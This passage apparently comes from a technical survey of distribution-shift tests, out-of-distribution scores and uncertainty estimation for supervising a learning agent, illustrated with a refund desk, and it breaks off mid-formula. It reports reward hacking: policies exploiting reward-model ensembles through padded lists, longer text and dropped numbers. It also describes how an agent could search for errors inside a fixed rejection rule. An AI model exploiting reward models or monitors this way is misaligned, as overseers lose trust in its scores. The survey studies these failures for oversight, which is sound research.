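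One of their tests computes the mean of each input feature, of its square, of products of features and so on, and rejects if any of these means differ too much between the two samples. If they match, simple polynomials have similar averages on both samples, which is enough to carry the error limit over for many kinds of rule. Another test first locates the true rule so precisely that only a thin band of inputs remains in doubt, then counts the new inputs inside it.

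These tests run efficiently for several standard kinds of rule, but only if the source inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, rejecting whole samples is computationally equivalent to abstaining on single inputs, which is believed to be intractable even for linear cut-offs. Linear cut-offs become tractable if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new sample. At the shop, this would mean asking supervisors to judge invented claims.

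Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because it requires the algorithm to accept only when the training and test distributions are identical. An algorithm that rejects at the slightest change can satisfy it, and an agent's data change slightly with every update. A "tolerant" version also requires acceptance when the two distributions are close, and the filtering method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues achieves this for a range of rules.

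Reward models output numbers, while the results above concern yes-or-no labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that predict numbers. If the algorithm accepts, the model's root-mean-square error on the target is at most the lowest source error of any network in the class, plus λ, plus ε. The running time is polynomial for smooth networks with one hidden layer, provided the source inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For deeper networks, the proven running time can grow exponentially with the number of units in the first layer and with 1/ε, and even faster with depth, so the result is far from covering a modern reward model. The guarantee also requires a limit on how extreme the true target values can be. The paper proves that some such limit is necessary, since a few enormous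 losses could greatly raise the average without being detectable from the inputs.

### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns Rejectron's search for rival models into a practical test called Detectron. Detectron trains a copy of the deployed model to keep fitting the old labels while disagreeing with the original on a small sample of new inputs. The training objective gives disagreement on all the new inputs combined less weight than one labelled case. Detectron trains up to five copies in sequence, each on the new inputs where the earlier copies still agreed with the original.

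A flexible model can learn to disagree even on ordinary data, so Detectron needs a baseline. The researchers repeated the procedure on 100 fresh samples from the source and set the threshold so that 5% of those runs raised an alarm. One version of the test uses the disagreement rate, and another uses entropy, which measures how evenly the models' combined predictions are spread over the possible answers.

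The table shows how often the entropy version detected a real shift, with the best result among seven other methods in brackets.

| Shift | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

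Detectron's advantage is largest for the hospital slides, where ten slides are almost always enough to detect a shift. With ten of the new photographs, it misses about two shifts in three. In a separate run on photographs, accuracy on the inputs where all models agreed rose as the number of copies grew, so the inputs they disagreed on early tended to be ones the original model got wrong.

Disagreement shows that the old labels allow more than one answer, but the deployed model's answer may still be correct. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a harmless shift on which a rival model can fit the old data and still disagree widely with the deployed model on the new data, which causes a false alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can also miss harmful shifts when the class of models is badly specified.

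How the copies are trained to disagree can also cause problems. With too much training, they disagree on everything, including ordinary data, and the test loses its power. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that with more than two possible labels, minimising the usual training objectives does not guarantee the most disagreement, even with unlimited data. The choice of what to disagree with also matters. The detector in *When to Trust a PFN* trains a model to move away from its own earlier answers. Replacing those answers with random labels made no difference on datasets with large shifts, but lowered AUROC by 9 to 10 points on two datasets with moderate shifts.

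### When the agent changes the target

All these methods assume that the target distribution stays fixed while they sample from it. An agent's target distribution changes with every policy update, so a certificate for one policy does not cover the next. If the correct labels stay the same and an update moves 2% of the probability from some cases to others, the label model's error can rise by up to 2 percentage points. After ten such updates, a certified error limit of 5% rises to 25%. To adjust the limit this way, the operator would also have to know how far each update moves the distribution, which cannot in general be estimated from finite samples.

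Goldwasser and colleagues show how to cover several targets at once by mixing samples from all of them. Covering k targets requires an error limit k + 1 times as strict, and the amount of labelled data needed grows with the square of that factor. For 30 policy versions, the limit is 31 times as strict and the learner needs roughly 960 times as many labelled cases. The learner also needs samples from all 30 policies in advance, although the later policies depend on what the agent learns from the earlier ones. Some work on conformal prediction instead tries to keep a guarantee valid while the policy changes.

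Testing again after each update raises the number of false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent tests is 64%, even when the data has not shifted. The cases in a sample should also be independent, which fifty steps from one customer conversation are not.

Each of these tests also needs a batch of past experience. By the time Detectron has ten laptop claims to examine, the agent may have paid all ten. Running the new policy in the background, without letting it act, solves only part of this problem, because it shows what the policy would decide on today's claims but not which claims customers would file if they learned that it pays.

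A late test can still protect the next update if the operator holds each batch back until the test finishes. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees fits this arrangement. It limits the errors on accepted cases even when an adversary who knows the model and the labelled data picks the whole batch, as long as the operator then runs Rejectron on that batch to decide what to reject. An agent that trains against the label model is rather like that adversary. But if it then trains against a fixed rejection rule, it can look for errors among the inputs the rule accepts, and the guarantee does not apply again until Rejectron is rerun on the new batch.

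## Scores for how unfamiliar an input is

If an agent must settle a single $900 claim now, a test on a batch of inputs comes too late. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score rates how unfamiliar each input is as it arrives. Most such scores use one of four quantities: a classifier's confidence, the distance between the input's features and those of normal data, an estimated density, or the error in rebuilding the input from a compressed copy.

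### Confidence

A classifier computes a number for each label it knows, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the model assigns to any option, and treating a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Suppose a model at the refund desk chooses between paying, refusing and asking for evidence. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for one claim give a maximum of 0.94, and logits of 1.2, 1 and 0.9 for another give 0.39, so the second claim looks more unfamiliar.

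The softmax discards some information. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score, log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), from 4.07 to 14.07. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the maximum softmax probability as a baseline that is still hard to beat. That probability is useful for ranking inputs but is a poor measure of confidence by itself, because networks often assign high probabilities to their wrong answers.

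### Distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the normal data, taking into account how the features vary together. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of features, μ is their average and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records each feature's variance and how each pair of features moves together. With two features, let a and b be the numbers of standard deviations by which they differ from their averages, and let r be their correlation. The formula becomes

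D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the features are the amount claimed and the price of the item, each with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $40. If the normal data follow a bell curve, 95% of them have a D² below 5.99, so 5.99 can serve as the threshold.

| Claim | a, b | D² if r = 0 | D² if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 for a $180 item | 2, 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| $180 for a $20 item | 2, −2 | 8 | 40 |
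| $900 for a $900 laptop | 20, 20 | 800 | 444 |

Without correlation, the first two claims are equally far from the centre and both raise an alarm. With a correlation of 0.8, a high claim for an expensive item is ordinary, so the first claim passes. The second claim breaks the usual pattern and now has a D² of 40.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this distance to the features inside a neural network. At each of several layers, it computes an average for each known label and a covariance matrix shared by all labels, then takes the distance to the nearest average. It combines the results across layers. Other methods use the distance to the k-th nearest training example instead. In the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), the performance of feature-based scores differed most between convolutional networks and transformers,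 and logit-based scores were the most consistent. An operator who changes the type of network would therefore have to retest a feature-based score.

### Density and reconstruction

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, and many such models can estimate the density p(x) of a new input. The score is −log p(x), which is high for unlikely inputs. This score depends on how one records the data, as in the earlier example with logarithms of claim amounts.

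An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input with an encoder g and rebuilds it with a decoder f. Its score is the reconstruction error,

‖x − f(g(x))‖².

*ARES* (2022) states the assumption behind this score: normal data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the input, and the network learns to rebuild only inputs near that surface.

Reconstruction error can miss an unfamiliar input, as the two refund features show. A linear autoencoder that may keep only one number does best by keeping the average of a and b and using it for both. It rebuilds the $180 claim for a $20 item as (0, 0), with an error of 8. The laptop claim lies far outside the normal data, but its a and b are equal, so the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly, with an error of 0. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows in experiments on tables and images that non-linear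 autoencoders can also rebuild distant anomalies perfectly.

### The objection to using a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula can't fix scores that rely on a trained classifier. The classifier is trained only to tell its known labels apart, so it may not learn the features that would distinguish a foreign input. Neither feature distances nor softmax probabilities measure whether an input came from another distribution. Feature distances measure only how unusual the learned features are, and softmax probabilities measure only how clearly one known label beats the others. A foreign input can have ordinary features and an obvious label, while an ordinary input can be ambiguous.

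The Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing in the earlier test with dogs because the network's features for dogs looked ordinary. They almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, even though the network correctly classified 95% of test images from the three classes it knew. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

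Li and colleagues then measured how much of the failure lies in the features and how much in the formula. For each of four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and foreign images. Real detectors have no foreign images to train on. On the harder foreign sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 1 "irreducible error". That term is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses.

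More of the error came from features irrelevant to the particular foreign set. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images to choose those directions, and with one of the networks, the best directions for detecting one foreign set made the others harder to detect.

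Confidence was misleading for both normal and foreign images. Many normal ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so networks are unsure how to label them. The AUROC for separating these photographs from new classes of object was only about 0.6. A threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign ones across 14 models and three foreign sets.

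A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar about 95% of the examples in a dataset outside its training data, built from image captions. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have worked as well. This failure may do little harm, because the dataset uses the same three labels as the training data and the model may judge many of the examples correctly. Failing to flag an object from a new class is worse, because every label the classifier could give it is wrong.

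### Attempted repairs

Larger models trained on more data learn more features, and their scores generally improve, but only slowly for new classes that resemble the old ones. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on an internet-scale collection of images, and its oracle still had an error above 5%.

Ensembles score an input by how much several models disagree about it. As the models train on more normal data, they converge on the same answers, and their disagreement can vanish even on unfamiliar inputs. In a small test with three classes, more training data made detection worse.

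Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known label the same probability on a collection of outlier inputs. This helped with most sets of new classes but not with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which the classifier should be able to handle.

Adding a "foreign" label has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers labelled as foreign. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The refund shop could train a detector on invented laptop claims. This would probably help with tablet claims, but hardly with twenty kettle claims that share an address.

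### What the scores can still catch

A detector can be useful without recognising every foreign input, and this is the best reply to Li and colleagues. The laptop claim in the worked example has a D² of 444 against a threshold of about 6. The calculation uses the amount and the price directly, so it does not depend on what a classifier learned. A dead camera or a corrupted file may be just as obvious, and the earlier simulator tests with noisy sensors and stuck engines support this.

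Some of Li and colleagues' own results support this reply. With one small transformer, a score based on the entropy of the predicted probabilities missed 81% of images from new classes similar to ImageNet's, but only 36% of close-ups of textures. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together also improved detection of textures for some models.

However, a shift that looks large to a person may be small for a network. Scores based on logits did no better than chance on one class of the textures, striped surfaces. These scores are therefore reasonable for detecting gross faults, but a low score is weak evidence that a case lies inside the support.

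### When foreign data look likelier than normal data

Generative models can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, although they seem to escape the objection because they learn the distribution of the inputs and not just the differences between labels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images.

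The model therefore assigned much higher likelihoods to the house-number images than to the CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2^3,300. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not correct it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

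Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. Under a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, data drawn from this curve average −0.5, while data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average −0.125, which is 0.375 higher per dimension. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference grows to 1,152. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but a smaller variance. As this explanation predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets, and images of a single colour scored higher still. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. A model like this would also assign an unusually high likelihood to a flood of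 identical refund claims with average values.

Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the models or in the use of density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the observation that a model's samples may usually fall outside the region of highest density. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has about 75 heads. On this view, a detector should check whether an input is typical, and flag inputs that are too likely as well as too unlikely.

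Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the failures on the models instead. Explaining them by typicality requires assuming that the process behind CIFAR-10 could produce a house number, though very rarely. They find this implausible but admit that nobody can test it. They also show that a small error in the model is enough to cause the failures. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that should have probability zero. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images, each of them gets 0.01/10,000, or 1 in a million. Each normal image gets slightly less, 0.99 in a million. Every foreign image is now more likely than every normal one, although 99% of the model's samples are normal and its average log-likelihood on normal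 data has fallen by only 0.01.

If Zhang and colleagues are right that real foreign images do not overlap with normal ones, a perfect density model would be a perfect detector, because foreign inputs would have density zero. Li and colleagues give a case where a perfect model is not the best detector. Normal data follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign data one around 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model is centred on 0, so it assigns −2 and 2 the same density, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger numbers, and reaches 0.92. The two results are compatible because the curves in this example overlap.

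More recent work keeps the likelihood but changes the input it is computed on. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) applies a generative model to the features of a pre-trained network instead of to pixels, and matches the leading methods. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) alters each input before computing its likelihood, making larger changes to inputs that are less like a stored set of normal examples. Both methods are limited by the quality of the representation or comparison they rely on.

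### What a detector can learn from normal data

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score for single inputs can beat guessing against every possible foreign distribution, even if it uses the exact density of the normal data. A score reduces each input to one number, and one can always construct foreign data for which that number has the same distribution as it does for normal data. For example, if the normal data follow a round, two-dimensional bell curve, their density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving every point onto one diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre leaves the distribution of density scores unchanged, so the score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

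Any guarantee must therefore specify which foreign distributions it covers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that see only labelled normal data. It defines detection as learnable if a single learner approaches the lowest error its class of rules allows as the data grow, for every pair of normal and foreign distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, detection is not learnable for any class that contains more than one detection rule.

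The obstacle is that normal and foreign claims can overlap. Suppose one kind of claim makes up 10% of normal claims and 40% of foreign ones, and nothing in a claim of this kind shows whether it is normal or foreign. Flagging this kind causes false alarms on 10% of normal claims, and accepting it misses 40% of foreign ones. Even a detector given both distributions exactly would make one of these errors. Flagging gives the lower total error only if more than 20% of all claims are foreign. A learner that has seen only normal claims cannot determine that share, so it cannot determine which rule is better.

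Garov and Chaudhuri's earlier result showed that removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour photograph has 256^3,072 possible versions, so the result is little help in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample contradicts an earlier conjecture by Fang's group that detection is learnable when the class of rules is simple enough. Each rule in the counterexample accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. However many accepted numbers the learner sees, infinitely many candidates for the excluded number remain.

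They also distinguish two forms of learnability. Under uniform learnability, one can calculate in advance how many normal cases are enough for a chosen error and confidence, whatever the distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner collects cases until it has enough, and it is certain to finish, but one can't set a limit on the number in advance. The table gives their results.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
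|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between normal and foreign cases | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex normal region, and normal data with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

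The minimum distance allows a simple detector. If every foreign claim differs by more than $20 from every possible normal claim, the shop can accept any claim within $20 of a labelled normal one. It will never accept a foreign claim, and false alarms become rarer as the labels fill the range. Because normal claims run only from $0 to $200, a few well-spread labels cover them all, and the shop can work out how large a sample it needs. With ten such features, covering the whole range could take billions of labels. For convex regions, the detector is the convex-hull test described earlier, which has the same problem in high dimensions.

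These conditions are hard to establish for a learning agent. The claim for a $210 coffee machine is only a few dollars from claims inside the support, so there is no $20 gap. Fang and colleagues describe detecting such nearby cases as an open question. If each update changes the agent's policy only a little, the agent will probably reach nearby cases before distant ones, and a detector designed for distant cases may miss this early drift.

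## Uncertainty that comes from missing data

Suppose ten supervisors review a $150 claim for a coat that the customer says arrived torn, and five would pay it while five would refuse. A label model trained on many such claims should predict a 50% chance of refusal. If a $5,000 claim for a home cinema then arrives, and nobody has labelled anything like it, the model might also predict 50% because it has no information about such claims. We therefore can't tell from the prediction alone whether supervisors disagree about claims like this one or have never labelled any.

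The uncertainty about the coat is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the outcome itself. A thousand more labels on torn coats would only confirm that supervisors split evenly. The uncertainty about the home cinema is epistemic, meaning that more data of the right kind would remove it, and the model would learn a great deal from even the first few labels on home cinemas. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conflicting annotations as a typical source of aleatoric uncertainty and insufficient training data as a typical source of epistemic uncertainty. A monitor that detects when an agent leaves the support of its supervision needs to measure the epistemic part.

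The boundary between the two depends on what the state records. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) points out that noise is irreducible only given the current set of features. If the shop asked for a photograph of the tear, the supervisors might agree.

### From a posterior to an ensemble

The Bayesian approach starts with a distribution over possible rules and gives more weight to those that fit the labels. The reweighted distribution is called the posterior, and its spread is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the only unknown is the share of claims of one kind that supervisors would refuse, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. After 1,000 labels that split evenly, the posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.016. With no labels, the mean is also 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29.

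Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the millions of weights in a neural network, so engineers usually approximate it with a deep ensemble. They train several copies of the network on the same labels, each from a different random start, and treat the copies as a sample from the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it trains only one network, then runs it many times on the same input, switching off a random set of units each time. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty and that deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation generally give better-calibrated results.

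A still cheaper method uses only a reward model's last layer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, take the list of features e that the network computes for a response and define the uncertainty as

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢ eᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all labelled responses, I is the identity matrix, and b and λ are constants. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and all 10,000 labelled responses have features (1, 0). A new response like them has an uncertainty of 0.01b, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b, a hundred times as much. Unlike an ensemble, this method does compare the input with the labelled data. But it inherits the weakness of other feature-based scores, since an unfamiliar response can have ordinary features.

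To test the method, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained a smaller one on its labels, and optimised a policy against the smaller one. The uncertainty rose as the two models' scores diverged. An ensemble of three even smaller models, chosen to match the total size, did worse on one of two datasets, and using five did not help. These small models may have been poor reward models, so the test is weak evidence about ensembles of full-sized ones.

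### Splitting the entropy

For a classifier, the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty starts from the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit for a 50–50 split and 0 for certainty. If p̄ is the average of the members' predictions p₁ to p_M, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which averages the uncertainty within each member and estimates the outcome noise. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which member to believe, and it estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

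The table applies this to three claims and an ensemble of four.

| Claim | Members' probabilities of refusal | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 coat, all members unsure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $5,000 home cinema, members disagree | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| $5,000 home cinema, members agree | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

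The first two claims have the same total entropy but different mutual information. In the last row, the mutual information is zero because all four members predict with 95% confidence that the home cinema claim should be paid, even though nobody has labelled a claim like it.

When the ensemble members predict numbers, uncertainty is measured by variance instead of entropy, and the total variance is the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their predictions. A standard reward model returns a score with no variance, so researchers use the spread of scores across the ensemble and have to estimate the noise in human judgement separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates this noise from how much annotators vary.

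### Do models disagree where data are missing?

Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs through disagreement among their members. Training makes the members agree near the labeled data, but it does not guarantee that they will disagree elsewhere. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) stresses that neither ensembles nor dropout explicitly compare an input with the training data, so their value for detecting unfamiliar inputs needs testing in each application. Rejectron and Detectron, described earlier, search for a rival model that fits the labels and disagrees elsewhere, whereas an ensemble contains only the rules that ordinary training happens to reach. If a rule that ignores the amount fits every label below $200, all the members may learn that rule, as in the last row of the table.

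In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) drew 20 datasets from a known curve and trained networks from 10 random starts on each. The spread across all these networks measures how much the predictions depend on both the random start and the particular sample of data. An ordinary deep ensemble of 10 networks, trained on one dataset, captured only the effect of the random start and so underestimated the total spread. Every other method they tried also underestimated it, including ensembles trained on resampled data.

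Shared bias caused a worse error. In one region the curve was complicated and almost free of noise, and the networks had not learned its shape and all made similar errors. The ensemble estimated high outcome noise and low epistemic uncertainty there, the reverse of the truth. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

Architecture can also make ensemble members agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets of linked items, such as molecules and roads. In earlier studies of image tasks, ensembles gave the correct answers about 20% more likelihood than single networks did. On these datasets, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for predicting numbers. The members barely disagreed, even on test data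 designed to differ from the training data, where their errors grew. Using ten members changed little.

One of the tasks was to predict traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at the sensors. The ensemble scored 2.39 on a penalty for assigning low probability to the true speeds, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that made the same prediction for every road. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method whose uncertainty grew with distance from the sensors, scored 0.98. The ensemble's members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to how these networks average information between neighbouring items, which keeps predictions smooth and limits disagreement between members. Reward models have a different architecture, so these figures do not apply to them, but any built-in tendency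 that all members share could have a similar effect.

Larger networks may make the problem worse. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and found that mutual information fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. One proposed explanation is that a wide network already averages over many internal sub-networks, so two wide networks resemble two large ensembles, whose averages tend to agree. Ten sub-networks extracted from a single wide network recovered much of the lost disagreement, which supports this explanation. However, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width. Disagreement can therefore fall in absolute terms and still rank inputs well, but disagreement among larger networks might never reach an alarm threshold chosen for smaller ones.

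### Language models' stated confidence

A simpler way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it how sure it is, or to sample several answers and see how much they vary. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes stated confidence as unreliable because models assess themselves poorly. It adds that token probabilities also depend on length and syntax.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how uncertainty scores respond to different sources of uncertainty. When a question had several valid answers, scores rose even for correct responses, because the model could choose among them. When a question was ambiguous, scores were lower than on questions the model got wrong, because it settled on one reading and answered consistently. For some models, asking for confidence in words worked better on ambiguous questions. The same failure could occur at the shop when a customer with two open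 orders writes "refund my order". The model may pick the same order in every sample, which would make its answers look certain.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that variation in answers reflects both ambiguity and missing knowledge, and proposes estimating ambiguity from the possible readings of a question instead. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction across the models and datasets tested.

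Even a perfect measure of a language model's knowledge would not fully solve the shop's problem. As with the laptop claim, general knowledge of the product does not show what the supervisors want, and the model's confidence might not fall when their judgements are missing.

### Reward models that diverge under optimisation

In an early study of reward-model ensembles, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to a language reward model's error. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

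Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this suspicion with models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, also with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and writing factually accurate news summaries.

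The 25 models were nearly indistinguishable on held-out labels. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then generated 64 summaries of each post and selected the one that a single reward model scored highest. That model scored the selected summary 2.21 points above a random one. The gain was 89% as large when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by models with different pretraining. With 16 summaries to choose from, two models gave the same summary the top score 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't. Reinforcement learning against one of the models reduced agreement further, so here the disagreement did grow as the policy moved away from the labelled data.

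Averaging the scores of five models made the choice more robust. With 64 summaries to choose from, the best one beat the output of the starting policy this often, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single model | 85.3% |
| Five models that differ in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% |
| Five models that differ in pretraining seed | 90.0% |

The larger reward model learned from the same preference labels as the models it evaluated, so it may share some of their errors. A second evaluator, a language model not trained on those labels, gave broadly the same ranking but detected more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning.

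None of the ensembles fully stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. In the conversation data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with varied pretraining, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the policy was trained to summarize news accurately, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. In each case all the members rewarded the change, so the policy could exploit the ensemble as it would a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

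### Searching for disagreement

Disagreement can also expose a reward model's weak points before a policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They kept only the responses that the target scored above an ordinary response and that produced an unusually large gap between the two models' scores.

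In a simulation with a known true reward, almost all of these responses were bad. On every held-out prompt, the search found a response that the target scored above average although its true score was about two standard deviations below average. Training a policy for too long against the target produced such responses on 1.3% of prompts. The method also worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the target had scored the worse response higher in 100% of sampled cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and Nvidia's larger model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

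Disagreement did much worse as a general measure of quality. Its correlation with true quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses from the adversarial search. The stronger correlation may partly reflect the search itself, which rewards a low score from the second model, and that score is already evidence of low quality. Still, the contrast suggests that large disagreement is a useful warning sign, while small differences in disagreement mean little. This is also relevant to methods that subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward during training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss a bad response if all the reward models score it highly.

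### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose five models judge a $5,000 claim, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98.6% of the time, because all five are rarely wrong at once. If they always make the same errors, every verdict is unanimous, but only 70% are right. Models with the same pretraining, architecture and labels fall between these extremes, and we can't tell where from their agreement alone.

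Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score is the true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u, all errors being independent with mean zero. For J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u),

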